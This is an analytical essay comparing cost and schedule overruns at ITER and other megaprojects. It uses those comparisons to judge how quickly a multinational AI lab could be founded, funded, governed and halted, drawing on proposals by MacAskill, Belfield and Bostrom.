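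Flyvbjerg's *What You Should Know About Megaprojects, and Why* (2014) reports that nine out of ten megaprojects go over budget, in both the public and private sectors. A strategy+business article on his later book, *Why do large projects go over budget?*, gives a figure of 91.5%, which includes projects that were late but within budget. In the 2026 data, 51% of projects cost more than estimated. Almost half of the projects in that sample are IT projects, and many of the others cost far less than a billion dollars, so nine in ten is probably the better guide for a project the size of ITER.

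By these standards the multinational projects look fairly ordinary. ITER's ratio of about 2 is slightly below the average for nuclear power stations, and the space station's 1.7 is slightly above the average for aerospace. Eurofighter did worse than the average defence project and the A400M did better, at least for the governments that bought it.

However, these averages are unreliable because a few very large overruns strongly affect them. About half of defence projects stay within budget, yet the mean overrun is 52%. For IT projects, *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (2022) finds such extreme overruns in part of the range that no stable average exists. Averaging eight multinational projects would therefore tell us very little.

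American science projects are a closer comparison. In October 1993 Congress cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider, a particle collider in Texas much larger than the LHC, after its estimated cost roughly doubled. Foreign governments had contributed very little. Four months earlier the space station, which had foreign partners, survived by a single vote. Cancelled projects have no final cost, so average overruns for completed projects leave out some of the worst failures. This probably lowers the average more for national projects than for multinational ones, since treaties make a project harder to cancel.

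The National Ignition Facility, a laser laboratory in California, opened in 2009, several years late and far over its first budget, even though it has a single owner, the US Department of Energy. Despite the overrun, in 2022 it became the first facility to release more energy from a fusion reaction than it had delivered to the fuel, not counting the energy needed to run the lasers.

NASA's James Webb Space Telescope went 450% over budget, according to strategy+business, though the percentage would be much smaller if measured from a later baseline. Europe and Canada supplied parts of the telescope, but NASA ran the project and paid most of the cost, so having several partners cannot explain much of the overrun.

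### Why simple comparisons mislead

Governments tend to share the projects that are too difficult or expensive for one country. Suppose that ordinary projects overrun by 20% and first-of-a-kind projects by 100%, whoever builds them. If eight out of ten shared projects are first-of-a-kind, but only two out of ten national ones are, the average overrun is 84% for shared projects and 36% for national ones. The shared projects' average is more than twice as high, even though the number of members has no effect in this example.

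New technology makes this problem worse. Flyvbjerg and colleagues argue that projects assembled from many identical units, such as solar farms, are much more predictable than one-of-a-kind projects. Nuclear waste stores, an example of the latter, overran by 233% on average. ITER and the space station are also near the one-of-a-kind extreme.

Optimistic estimates also make the comparison harder. Flyvbjerg describes a "survival of the unfittest", in which the projects that win approval are often those with the most underestimated costs. Having to persuade seven governments may put a project's founder under even more pressure to give a low estimate, though a founder who has to persuade only the US Congress also has plenty of reason to do so.

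Comparing overruns can also make joint projects look better than they are, because their budgets already include the expected extra cost of collaboration. Flyvbjerg's data start at the investment decision, so they leave out the years of negotiation before it.

Total duration is harder to hide. Among Flyvbjerg's 23 types of project, the longest average time from investment decision to opening is 14 years. ITER took 21 years to reach a treaty and will need another 28 years, twice that average, to open.

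### ITER against other fusion machines

Comparing ITER with other fusion projects removes some of the differences in technology. JT-60SA, a smaller tokamak in Japan, belongs to the EU and Japan and came out of the same 2005 bargain that put ITER in France. It produced its first plasma in October 2023, according to El Español's *Europa y Japón preparan un experimento de fusión nuclear* (2026). That was 18 years after the bargain, compared with 29 years for ITER if it starts in 2034.

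First plasma overstates JT-60SA's lead over ITER, though. Like the symbolic plasma that ITER dropped from its schedule, it was a low-power test, and the operators then shut the machine down for about two years of upgrades. They installed a new inner wall and more heating equipment, and wound two coils eight metres across inside the vessel, according to OKDiario's *The world’s largest operating tokamak, JT-60SA, has begun integrated commissioning*. JT-60SA's next experiments, a six-month campaign, are due to begin at the end of 2026. By then the project will have taken 21 years, which reduces its lead from 11 years to eight.

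JT-60SA is also a less demanding project than ITER. Its plasma current will reach about 5.5 megaamperes, compared with ITER's 15, and its purpose is to support ITER's research. If two members needed two decades for this machine, ITER would probably have been slow with only two members as well.

The United States has had long delays with a fusion machine that it owns alone. The National Spherical Torus Experiment, a compact tokamak at Princeton, closed for an upgrade in 2010, ran for ten weeks in 2016 and stopped when a magnet coil failed. In December 2025, more than nine years after the failure, the laboratory's director hoped to restart it the following summer, according to the Congressional Research Service.

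Private firms look much faster. Commonwealth Fusion Systems spun out of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2018 and has raised $4 billion, according to World Nuclear News' *Commonwealth Fusion Systems raises a further USD1 billion* (2026). It is building SPARC, a compact tokamak that it expects to release more than ten times the energy used to heat the plasma. ITER aims for about the same gain.

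SPARC was roughly 80% built when the company announced its latest funding round in the summer of 2026, its chief executive told Fusion Energy Base. The company now plans to switch it on in 2027, about two years later than it intended in 2018. In January 2026, it expected to install all 18 main magnets by the end of the summer, according to Génération-NT's *CFS : la fusion nucléaire passe à la vitesse supérieure*. In late August, an engineer quoted in Shankland's *Why CFS is confident we'll demonstrate net fusion energy* (2026) said the company had tested 13, which suggests it missed the summer target. Shankland works for the company, so his confidence in SPARC deserves some caution.

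A two-year slip is still very small beside ITER's 18. Most of the difference could have causes other than the number of owners:

- **Newer magnets.** SPARC uses high-temperature superconductors, which allow a stronger magnetic field and a smaller machine. The company proved its design in 2021, about 13 years after ITER's suppliers began making conductor.
- **Different aims.** SPARC should produce 50–100 megawatts of fusion power, compared with ITER's 500. ITER will also carry far more instruments and test materials for future power plants.
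- **Earlier research.** Shankland credits decades of tokamak research, much of which governments paid for.
- **Choosing the winner.** There were 66 private fusion projects in February 2026, according to Techniques de l’Ingénieur. Commonwealth has raised about 30% of the industry's capital, so it is hardly a typical firm.

The company's supply chain is more informative, since it includes over 1,000 suppliers in more than 30 countries, according to Khaleej Times' *US fusion firm orders record 10,000km of superconducting tape from Japan's Fujikura* (2026). Evidently a project can buy parts from many countries and still build quickly if one owner controls the design and chooses the suppliers. Unlike ITER's domestic agencies, Commonwealth's suppliers have no protected right to their components, and none has a seat on a council that can veto the company's budget.

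Other firms are further behind or are trying different designs. Japan's Helical Fusion has largely finished the first coil of its pilot reactor and plans to test the completed machine around 2030, according to Cyprus Mail's *Japan’s fusion energy startup to begin power-on tests at pilot reactor* (2026). The American company Helion achieved measurable deuterium-tritium fusion in February 2026. No private firm has yet produced more fusion energy than it put into the plasma, so it is too early to say that private ownership works better.

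### Causes that need several members

A multinational project can have a treaty that expires before its main experiment, a foreign government that vetoes its budget, or a top job reserved for a particular nationality. These causes of trouble don't arise in national projects, although a fight over the site can. We can be very confident that these three causes are real, since ITER's treaty and negotiating papers document them.

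The size of these effects is much less certain. The best figures come from British weapons programmes, where managers and auditors attributed about 40% of the delay to working with other countries, but a figure from fighter aircraft may not apply to a reactor. A share between a quarter and a half seems reasonable for a project that decides by consensus, but this is a judgement, not a measurement.

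The effect on cost is even harder to estimate. Flyvbjerg reports that in major construction projects, each extra year is associated with about 4.64 percentage points more overrun. At that rate, the 22 months of delay that auditors attributed to Eurofighter's partners would have added about 9 points, a small part of the overrun, since Britain's development cost more than doubled. ITER's 18-year delay would add 84 points, or most of its overrun. The rate is a correlation, and applying it to an 18-year delay is risky, but it suggests that whatever delayed ITER also caused much of its extra cost.

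### Causes that many members make worse

Dividing a large machine's parts among governments makes them harder to fit together, as with ITER's divertor and ESS's in-kind parts. But late design changes also delayed ITER's buildings, which Europe built largely by itself. Having many members probably made such problems more frequent and slower to settle, and the evidence for this is fairly good.

Having more members also makes funding cuts more frequent. If each legislature has a 10% chance of badly cutting its contribution in a given year, a project with seven members has a 52% chance of at least one such cut, compared with 10% for a national project. Each cut removes a smaller share of the budget, but it can still stop the work if the member responsible makes an essential magnet. The other six members will probably keep paying, however, so complete cancellation is less likely.

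### Causes that all megaprojects share

Immature designs, low early estimates, new technology and growing requirements cause overruns under every form of ownership. The F-35 and the Webb telescope had all of these problems with one country in charge. The corroded pipes in ITER's thermal shield and the failed coil at Princeton were both ordinary engineering failures. Confidence in this conclusion is high because the same causes appear in thousands of projects, run by private companies as well as governments.

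A single owner would therefore have spared ITER many years of negotiation and probably several years of construction, but the reactor would still have been expensive and late. CERN's record suggests that better voting rules and more cash could have saved some of that time without removing any members, though CERN had other advantages. Eight projects are too few to separate all these effects, so any precise figure for how much of ITER's overrun its members caused is a guess.

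## Testing which causes of delay would affect a joint AI lab

ITER will start nine years later than its members planned in 2016, and it will still be worth using. A joint AI lab that finished a model nine years late would have wasted its money. Even a one-year delay would probably leave it well behind the leading companies.

### The pace to be matched

Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, combines more than 50 tests into an index of how capable language models are. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. From February 2024 to June 2026 the lead changed 17 times, and the median leader held it for about seven weeks. The count includes very small improvements, some within the margin of error, so important changes were less frequent.

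At that rate, the lead would change three or four times between a council's six-monthly meetings, and about seven times during the year that approval took in the earlier ITER budget example.

The largest data centres go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) gives a wider range based on Epoch's data, from just over a year to about 3.6 years. In its work on build times, Epoch AI measures from when builders begin clearing land, which mostly excludes the time spent finding a site and a power supply.

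The computing capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If this continues, a data centre designed to match today's record but opened in two years will have about a tenth of the record capacity by then. The growth may slow, because companies wait longer for chips and buildings as their projects get bigger, as Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues. Microsoft recently cut its planned spending for 2026 by $5 billion because outside suppliers delivered capacity late.

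Even so, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expect to make $720–740 billion of capital investments in 2026, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). That is about $2 billion a day. ITER's whole cost is about $20 billion by the Congressional Research Service's figures, which equals ten days of this spending. The US Department of Energy's estimate is $65 billion, or about a month of it.

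A joint lab would need far less than the four companies' $700 billion, which covers many sites used largely to serve customers. The cost of one large site is a better guide. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* estimates a typical cost of $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, including $30 billion for computing hardware. A one-gigawatt site would therefore cost about twice as much as ITER, and the members would have to pay for it over a few years instead of a few decades.

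### JUPITER, a supercomputer with three public funders

Governments have already bought large computers together. The EU and participating countries created the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC) in 2018. It owns JUPITER, Europe's most powerful supercomputer, which is at the Jülich research centre in western Germany. Most of the dates come from a timeline in *JUPITER*, by Lippert, Michielsen and colleagues (2025).

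| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| December 2021 | EuroHPC invites bids to host the machine |
| June 2022 | EuroHPC selects Jülich |
| December 2022 | Hosting agreement |
| October 2023 | Contract with the suppliers, Eviden and ParTec |
| April 2024 | Foundation ready |
| January–May 2025 | Installation |
| September 2025 | Inauguration |

EuroHPC took 22 months to go from the invitation to a signed contract, and the suppliers and Jülich took another 23 months to get the machine ready for its inauguration. Almost half of the total time therefore passed before EuroHPC ordered the computer, though some of that time went on design and comparing suppliers, which a company would also have to do.

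The physical installation was fairly quick, ending 13 months after the foundation was ready, partly because the design uses about 50 container modules instead of a conventional building. But when the parties signed the contract, Forschungszentrum Jülich expected a launch in 2024 (*Europe’s Exascale Supercomputer in Its Starting Blocks*, 2023), and the first users did not get access until May 2025.

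JUPITER's cost seems to have stayed under control. The hosting agreement set a maximum budget of €500 million, according to the European Commission, and the state government gave about the same figure at the inauguration (MKW NRW, 2025). EuroHPC pays half of the total, which includes six years of operation, and the German federal government and the state of North Rhine-Westphalia pay a quarter each. The purchase, installation and maintenance came to €273 million, according to EuroHPC JU's *Procurement contract for JUPITER, the first European exascale supercomputer, is signed* (2023). The price was much easier to predict than that of a fusion magnet because nobody had to invent the chips.

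EuroHPC bought JUPITER for AI, such as training language models, and for scientific simulations, such as those of the climate, new materials and the human heart. It has about 24,000 Nvidia chips and draws about 16 megawatts in the standard speed test. A one-gigawatt site would draw roughly 60 times as much power.

JUPITER could still train a fairly large model. ap Verlag's *JUPITER* (2026) puts its theoretical speed for AI calculations at over 40 exaflops, or 40 billion billion operations a second. At 40% of that speed, the whole machine would need about seven weeks to match the computation that Epoch estimates went into GPT-5, and about a year for Grok 4. Both models came out in 2025, and Epoch calls both estimates speculative.

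No single project is likely to get all of JUPITER for that long. By June 2026, more than 120 projects had applied for time on it. EU state aid rules limit commercial use to 20% of its yearly capacity, according to TechCentral.ie's *Red tape and complex funding model leave Germany’s Jupiter supercomputer underused* (2026), which relays a report by the German newspaper Handelsblatt. A company using a fifth of JUPITER would need about eight months for a training run the size of GPT-5's.

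Companies could not use JUPITER for several months after it opened. The funders disagreed about who should pay for training large models, and the operator was still working on prices in July 2026. One firm, Tilde, got access sooner by applying through the EU instead of through Germany. Such a delay is a nuisance for a scientific computer but would do serious damage to an AI lab, because idle chips lose value as newer ones arrive, and JUPITER's are already a generation old.

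For its second machine of this class, Alice Recoque in France, EuroHPC selected the host in June 2023 (CEA, *Decision of EuroHPC Joint Undertaking*, 2023) and signed the contract in November 2025 (EuroHPC JU, *Contract Signed for Alice Recoque, Europe's New Exascale Supercomputer*, 2025). That took 29 months, compared with 16 for JUPITER, so experience with the first machine did not make this step faster.

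### Eight causes of delay

The table gives a judgement of how much each cause would harm a joint AI lab, compared with how much it harms a project like ITER.

| Cause | Chips, power and buildings | Research and training |
|---|---|---|
| Founding negotiations | More | More, unless work starts before the treaty |
| Unanimous budget changes | More | Less, unless members control computing time |
| Yearly appropriations | More | About the same |
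| National work shares | Less for chips, more for sites | Less |
| In-kind parts | Less | Hardly any |
| Staff quotas and public pay | Less | Much more |
| Host-state licensing | Less, but power is a problem | Hardly any |
| Export controls and clearance | More | Much more |

### Founding negotiations and budget votes

ITER's founders needed 21 years to reach a treaty, which is far too long for AI. JUPITER's 22 months are a more hopeful precedent, but EuroHPC already existed and only three bodies had to pay, so a new organisation with seven governments would probably take longer. Even in 22 months, the lead in AI would change about 14 times.

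Choosing a site could be easier for an AI lab than it was for ITER, because the lab can have several data centres and put its researchers somewhere else. Research could also begin on rented computers before governments ratify a treaty, much as the space station's partners started work under a provisional arrangement. But good researchers may not want to join a lab whose treaty might never be ratified.

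Requiring unanimous budget votes would hurt a joint AI lab most when it needs more computing. If the capacity of the largest site keeps doubling every seven months, it will more than triple during a year-long wait for approval. ITER can usually build the same component a year later at a somewhat higher price, but an AI lab would have to buy much more computing than it had asked for to be in the same position relative to its competitors.

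Most research decisions do not need a bigger budget. When an experiment fails, a manager can give its chips to another team the same day without amending a procurement arrangement. This flexibility is AI's largest advantage over fusion in a joint project, but members could easily lose it. EuroHPC and Germany divide computing time on JUPITER according to what each invested. If seven governments each controlled a share of a lab's chips, a large training run would need the consent of all seven, and every change of plan could start another negotiation.

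### Yearly appropriations

If ITER's members built a one-gigawatt site and divided the $44 billion as they divide ITER's construction cost, each non-host member would owe $4 billion. Spread over two years, that is $2 billion a year, about nine times the $225 million a year that the US Department of Energy once planned to spend on ITER.

A flat yearly budget would be particularly harmful. It suits salaries reasonably well, but most of a data centre's cost comes before it can be used. If the lab spread its chip purchases over ten years, it would end up with mostly old chips.

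Companies have to persuade investors, who can also lose patience. Amazon, Alphabet and Meta all spent more cash than they took in during the third quarter of 2026, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, citing the Financial Times. Alphabet's shares fell almost 13% in a day after its results disappointed the market (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*). Alphabet could still plan to raise $85 billion by selling securities, without waiting for seven legislatures to pass a budget.

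A missed payment would do less damage to a joint AI lab than a missed delivery would do to ITER. ITER cannot complete its reactor if a member with a 9% share fails to deliver a sector of the vacuum vessel. If a lab member with the same share does not pay for its chips, the lab has 9% fewer chips, and a training run that would have taken 100 days takes about 110, assuming the model still fits on the smaller system.

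### Work shares and parts in kind

Software has no physical components like ITER's coils to divide among countries, so a government has less reason to demand that its industry make a particular part. It could still ask for one research team per country, with one working on data and another on safety tests. This would work badly because the teams would need to work together every day. But it would be easier to reverse than ITER's division of the reactor, because no country would have built a factory for its share of the work.

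The chip market leaves little work to divide among member countries. JUPITER's contract included a main section with Nvidia chips and a smaller one with a new European processor, Rhea. In June 2025 the main section was the fourth-fastest supercomputer in the world, while Lippert and colleagues still listed the European section as the next module. Because the two sections could run separately, the delay to the European one did not stop the project. This was sensible engineering, and it let the funders support a European supplier without making the whole project depend on it.

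Governments would more likely fight over the data centres themselves. EuroHPC chose a host for its JUPITER supercomputer at the same time as hosts for smaller machines in Greece, Hungary, Ireland and Poland, according to EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC Joint Undertaking announces five sites to host new world-class supercomputers* (2022). It now plans seven much larger AI "gigafactories" and hopes to raise €30 billion for them, mostly from private investors, according to Clubic's *Pour peser davantage dans l'IA face aux États-Unis, l'Europe ouvre ses supercalculateurs*. On Epoch's figures, €30 billion would buy about 0.8 gigawatts of server power at one site, or a little over 0.1 gigawatts at each of seven.

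Seven sites may serve thousands of researchers and small companies well, but they would be a serious handicap for training one very large model, because the chips have to exchange data constantly, which is much harder over long distances. Dividing the work among members in a way that would only make a rocket more expensive could therefore prevent an AI lab from doing its main job.

In-kind contributions would cause less trouble than at ITER if they consisted of standard chips, electricity or finished buildings. The lab could test a rack of chips on delivery and return any that failed. Chips of several different designs would be harder to use, because engineers would have to adapt their software to each.

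Fixed credits would also work badly. Suppose the members agree in 2026 that each hour of computing on an advanced chip is worth $3 of credit. In 2029 a member could earn the same $3 an hour with old chips as with new ones several times faster, so it would offer the lab its old chips and keep the new ones for its own companies.

### Staff quotas and public pay

A joint lab's biggest disadvantage compared with a company would probably be in hiring and keeping staff. Few people have experience of training the most capable models, and their employers can pay them far more than a public laboratory normally does. ITER also needed scarce specialists, but for most of its history no private company was building a comparable reactor. CERN can attract physicists at public salaries partly because no other employer has a Large Hadron Collider. An AI researcher unhappy with a joint lab's pay or slow management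 could move to a company with a larger computer.

National staffing quotas like the one Japan won at ITER would make the shortage worse, because experience in AI is concentrated in very few firms. The six models that led Epoch's index for longest all came from two American companies, OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies employ people from many countries, so a quota based on nationality would do less harm than one based on where people work now, but it would still exclude good candidates.

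Data centres also need skilled staff, and TechCentral.ie reports that a severe shortage of specialists in Germany made JUPITER's problems worse. The joint lab could hire contractors to build and run much of its hardware, but outsourcing decisions about what to train next would be harder, because the lab would exist to make those decisions itself.

### Licensing and electricity

ITER has to satisfy the French nuclear regulator, but a joint lab's data centre would need nuclear approval only if it had its own nuclear plant. The lab would still need building permits and a lot of electricity. American companies choose places like Texas, which has plenty of natural gas and less red tape, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*.

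Epoch's figures imply that one gigawatt is about 3% of Britain's generating capacity and a little under 2% of France's. Either country could therefore host a large site, but would need new power stations to host many. The main danger in a joint project is that governments choose the site in a political bargain and then find that the grid connection will take years. But a host government that wants the lab could speed up the permits, so this cause of delay might be no worse for a joint lab than for a company.

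Research and training need little official approval today. If governments later required a licence to train or release a powerful model, companies would presumably need one too, so the requirement would not make the joint lab fall behind them.

### Export controls and security clearance

The best AI chips depend on American designs, and the United States restricts their sale to China, so a lab with the same members as ITER might not be able to put its main computer in some member countries. A lab without the United States would need American permission to buy the best chips, or would have to use weaker ones. Canada joined EuroHPC in autumn 2026, but Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, quoted by Clubic, says Europeans and Canadians still depend on the United States, where companies are building gigawatt-scale sites.

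Secrecy in research is the harder problem. Drawings of an ITER magnet are of little use without manufacturing experience, but anyone with enough chips can run a trained model from a copy of its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. A thief could copy a model within hours, even if it had cost billions of dollars to train.

Member governments would want to vet the lab's staff, and each would probably trust its own checks more than the others'. If clearance took six months, the leading AI model would change three or four times before a new researcher saw the lab's most important work. Governments could also disagree about whom to admit. Close allies might accept one another's checks, but it is very hard to imagine the United States, China and Russia doing so.

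## Designing a joint AI lab for speed, and the case for a slower one

The usual argument against a joint AI lab is that it would fall behind. The argument has four premises:

1. Rivals will keep developing frontier AI.
2. Governments that pay for a joint lab will have to share control of it.
3. Shared control slows decisions.
4. A lab that is slower than its rivals loses its purpose.

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom doubts that an international "CERN for AGI" could match a company's speed. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do nearly all the work people can.) He notes that no international body runs a frontier AI project today and, as far as is publicly known, no government does either.

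### Testing the four premises

Rivals intend to continue. When the head of Anthropic called for slower progress in September 2026, President Trump answered that "whoever wins AI wins", and China's Global Times called the proposal an attempt to curb Chinese AI, according to the commentator Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. But the founders of a joint lab could restrict their rivals, because few companies can train frontier models and likely members such as the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea supply much of what chipmakers need. This is a good answer in principle, but it would require the founders to control an industry as well as run a laboratory.

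Governments do not always insist on sharing control. The F-35's partners paid for an aircraft that the United States controls, and some allies might accept similar terms to get access to the best AI. But they would risk losing that access, and a government that remembers Britain's experience with nuclear weapons will want more than a promise. Bostrom recalls that the United States had promised Britain in writing that the two would cooperate fully on nuclear work after the Second World War. Congress cut Britain off in 1946, and Britain had to develop its own bomb at great expense.

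Shared control slowed decisions at ITER, but whether it would do so elsewhere depends on which decisions the members share. Members of a joint AI lab could vote on the budget and on releasing models, and leave experiments, hiring and chip purchases to managers. CERN's members decide by majority vote, and the Large Hadron Collider was only three years late, though a delay that long would be disastrous for an AI lab.

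Whether a slower lab is useful depends on what its founders want. A year-old model may be good enough if they want safety research or some independence from American firms, but not if they want the best model for their companies and armed forces. Miles Brundage, in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, proposes that countries and companies first collaborate on secure data centres and safety research, and pool their work on capabilities later. The lab would not need to be ahead of its competitors to take those first steps.

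The argument that a joint lab would fall behind is therefore convincing if the lab has ITER's rules, faces open competition and aims to lead. It is much weaker if any of these conditions does not hold.

### What each remedy speeds up

A joint lab needs speed in founding the organisation, building computing capacity, and deciding to stop or release a system. A rule that speeds up one of these can slow another. The table lists the main remedies with a judgement of each.

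| Remedy | Founding | Building capacity | Stopping or releasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash instead of components | Slower, because legislatures prefer to spend at home | Faster | No effect |
| Majority or weighted votes | Slower, because governments must agree to be outvoted | Faster | Faster, if the majority wants to act |
| Lead partner | Faster, if everyone accepts the leader | Faster | Faster, if the leader wants to act |
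| Existing company as manager | Much faster | Much faster | Fast, but the company may profit from continuing |
| Multi-year funding | Slower, because legislatures give up yearly control | Much faster | Little effect |

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Haydn Belfield (2024) suggests a workable form of multi-year funding. Companies will have ordered the current generation of chips before governments finish negotiating, so the project would commit in advance to buying the next generation. Members would pay for one cluster at a time and decide every year or two whether to build another.

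This gives legislatures a regular chance to leave without letting them stop a half-built cluster. But a slow vote could leave the lab waiting between clusters, so members should vote on the next one while the current one is under construction.

### Intelsat and its American manager

Intelsat, an international organisation that ran communications satellites, is the best evidence that a joint venture can move fast. Its members signed the founding agreements in 1964, and it launched its first satellite in 1965. COMSAT, the American company that managed the system, had ordered that satellite before the members signed, according to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025).

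So most of the speed came from joining a project that one country had already started. This lesson is useful for an AI lab because several companies already have researchers, chips and working models. But we can learn little from it about how quickly governments can build something together from nothing.

### The United States with 52% of the votes

The philosopher William MacAskill models a plan on Intelsat in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to develop AGI. The United States would have 52% of the votes, enough to make most decisions alone. Major decisions, such as choosing the company or deploying a model, would need two thirds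 of the votes and the consent of two thirds of the founders.

The plan should make the lab quick to found. A small group would sign an interim treaty and settle the permanent arrangements later, by 2045 or five years after AGI, whichever comes first. The drawback is that the allies may have very little bargaining power left when they negotiate the permanent terms.

Routine decisions would be fast too, but some safeguards would be slow. MacAskill wants to encrypt the model's weights and divide them among the founders, so that nobody can decrypt them unless six of the nine agree. If this applied to the working copy, researchers would need six governments' permission to use the model, so the founders would have to give standing approval for each stage of work.

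The voting rule also has a gap that could give the United States a two-thirds majority by itself. Votes depend on equity, but companies that buy equity cannot vote. If companies bought all of the 23% available to later investors, the United States would hold at least 52 of the remaining 77 votes, or 67.5%. The only remaining check would be the requirement for six founders' consent, which the plan's draft treaty omits.

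MacAskill proposes getting ahead of rivals by funding training runs three or ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt. If rivals' training runs grow as fast as the largest data centres, which double in capacity every seven months, rivals would close a threefold gap in about 11 months and a tenfold gap in about 23. A budget dispute that delayed the lab by a year would therefore eliminate a threefold lead.

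MacAskill expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. Buying such a lead with a run three times as large would therefore cost about $3 trillion, of which the United States would owe almost $1.6 trillion. He admits that even $1 trillion might be politically difficult, which is one reason he wants to start soon. The lab is more likely to get a lead by restricting its rivals than by outspending them.

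### An allied partnership led by Washington

Belfield goes further than MacAskill and gives the allies no formal vote. He thinks consensus and the usual voting systems all risk gridlock or the United States being outvoted, so he expects the US government to decide after notifying or consulting its allies and the companies involved. The allies could still object or leave. Their bargaining power would come from what they supply, such as Dutch chipmaking machines and British and Canadian researchers.

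This would speed up decisions, much as NASA's lead does on the space station, but it would not remove the other causes of delay. Belfield compares his partnership with the F-35 programme, which he notes is notorious for its overruns. He also warns that protecting the models from foreign spies would mean intrusive vetting, windowless rooms and a ban on personal devices, which would probably hurt recruitment and slow research.

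He would probably put the computers close together in the United States. In one experiment he cites, training a small model across separate sites took 1.7 to 2.3 times as long. MacAskill would put half of the computing power in other founding countries to make an American takeover harder. MacAskill's arrangement is safer for the allies, but the lab could lose much of its lead.

Even with one government in charge, the partnership would take a long time to set up. Belfield says the institutions he proposes, which also include an inspection agency and an agreement on chips, may take years or decades to build.

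### Buying shares instead of signing a treaty

If AGI may be only a few years away, Bostrom thinks it is better to start from existing AI companies. Investors and governments around the world would buy shares in one or more of them. The host government would regulate these companies and promise not to seize them. Governments could start at once and leave treaties for later, because company law and stock markets already exist and much of the money would come from private investors.

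Bostrom is right that this is the fastest option to set up. It also keeps the companies' existing managers and staff, so it should do little harm to building capacity. But it gives other governments much less control than a joint lab would. In his example, different classes of share carry one, ten or 1,000 votes. If a company had 90 one-vote shares and ten 1,000-vote shares, the holders of the one-vote shares would get 90% of the profits and less than 1% of the votes. Bostrom's vote weights are only an illustration, and founders could choose fairer ones. The host government could still ban exports of the company's best models, whatever the foreign shareholders wanted.

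Buying stock is clearly better than founding a laboratory for a government that mainly wants a share of the profits, but it is a poor substitute if the government wants a say in whether anyone releases a dangerous system.

### Why some people want a slower frontier

Many people who work on frontier AI now think it is moving too fast. In late July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement warning that AI companies may be close to automating their own research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. The statement, reproduced in the blogger Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down. Zvi points out that it does not ask for a slowdown now.

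The signatories want international tools because each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a prisoner's dilemma in which all the labs might be better off going slower, but one that slows by itself falls behind.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling for companies to slow the improvement of their models so that safety work could catch up. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he proposed three steps: outside evaluators would work inside each company, companies in democratic countries would agree on standards and limits, and their governments would then seek agreement with authoritarian ones. He thought even "an extra year or two" could greatly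 reduce the danger. In November, his *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) added principles for legislation.

None of these proposals requires a joint lab, but a joint lab could help. If the leading companies merged their frontier work, they would no longer have to race one another. The lab could then slow down until outsiders caught up, a limit Brundage accepts. Threefold spending might give the lab an 11-month lead, which would let it pause for at most about 11 months before a rival trained an equally large model. It could pause for longer only if outsiders agreed to pause too.

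MacAskill would use rewards and penalties to hold non-members to the same training limit as members. Members would need the lab's permission to train a model with more than 10^27 operations, about two years of computing on Europe's JUPITER supercomputer. Non-members that respected the limit would receive a share of the profits and access to some models. Members would cut off trade in AI with those that did not. Belfield would deny advanced chips to countries that do not regulate frontier AI to an agreed standard.

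The obvious difficulty is China, which has its own AI companies, is developing its own chips, and has little reason to accept a limit set by a mostly American organisation. The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) argues that a global pause is not a viable way to govern AI. That may be too pessimistic about a limited agreement with inspections, but the official reactions to Amodei's essay give little reason for optimism.

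Bostrom raises an even better objection to using a joint lab to slow frontier AI development. If the major powers were willing to stop their own frontier projects, they might be able to agree to do so without a joint lab. He allows that a country might give up its project more readily for a shared one than for an American company. Still, most of the slowdown would come from the binding agreement to stop, so governments that mainly want slower development should negotiate that agreement first.

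Governments can also restrict releases without restricting research. Elon Musk said research was unlikely to slow but companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. The United States has already delayed releases on its own. Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks in 2026 to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of another, Fortune (2026) reports. However, withholding a model does not necessarily slow frontier development, because its developer can still use it to help build the next one.

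### Would unanimity help or harm an urgent halt?

The effect of a unanimity rule depends on what happens when the members disagree. One member can prevent a halt if training continues until everyone votes to stop it, but can force a halt if training needs everyone's agreement to continue.

Suppose a lab has seven members. In a real emergency, each has a 90% chance of supporting a halt in time. In an ordinary month, each has a 2% chance of wanting one for a bad reason. Brundage, for example, worries that a country with a secret AI project might use its vote to slow the lab and catch up. If the members decide independently, the results are:

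| Members needed to stop training | Chance of stopping in an emergency | Needless halts |
|---|---|---|
| All seven | 48% | Almost never |
| Five | 97% | Almost never |
| Two | Over 99.9% | About one every 11 years |
| One | Over 99.9% | About three every two years |

Requiring all seven members to agree to a halt is clearly the worst rule for an emergency. Letting any one member stop the lab is safe but would tempt members to threaten a halt in other disputes. On these numbers, requiring two members to agree looks best. The exact percentages mean little, though, because they assume that governments decide independently. Real governments would see the same test results and might all misread them.

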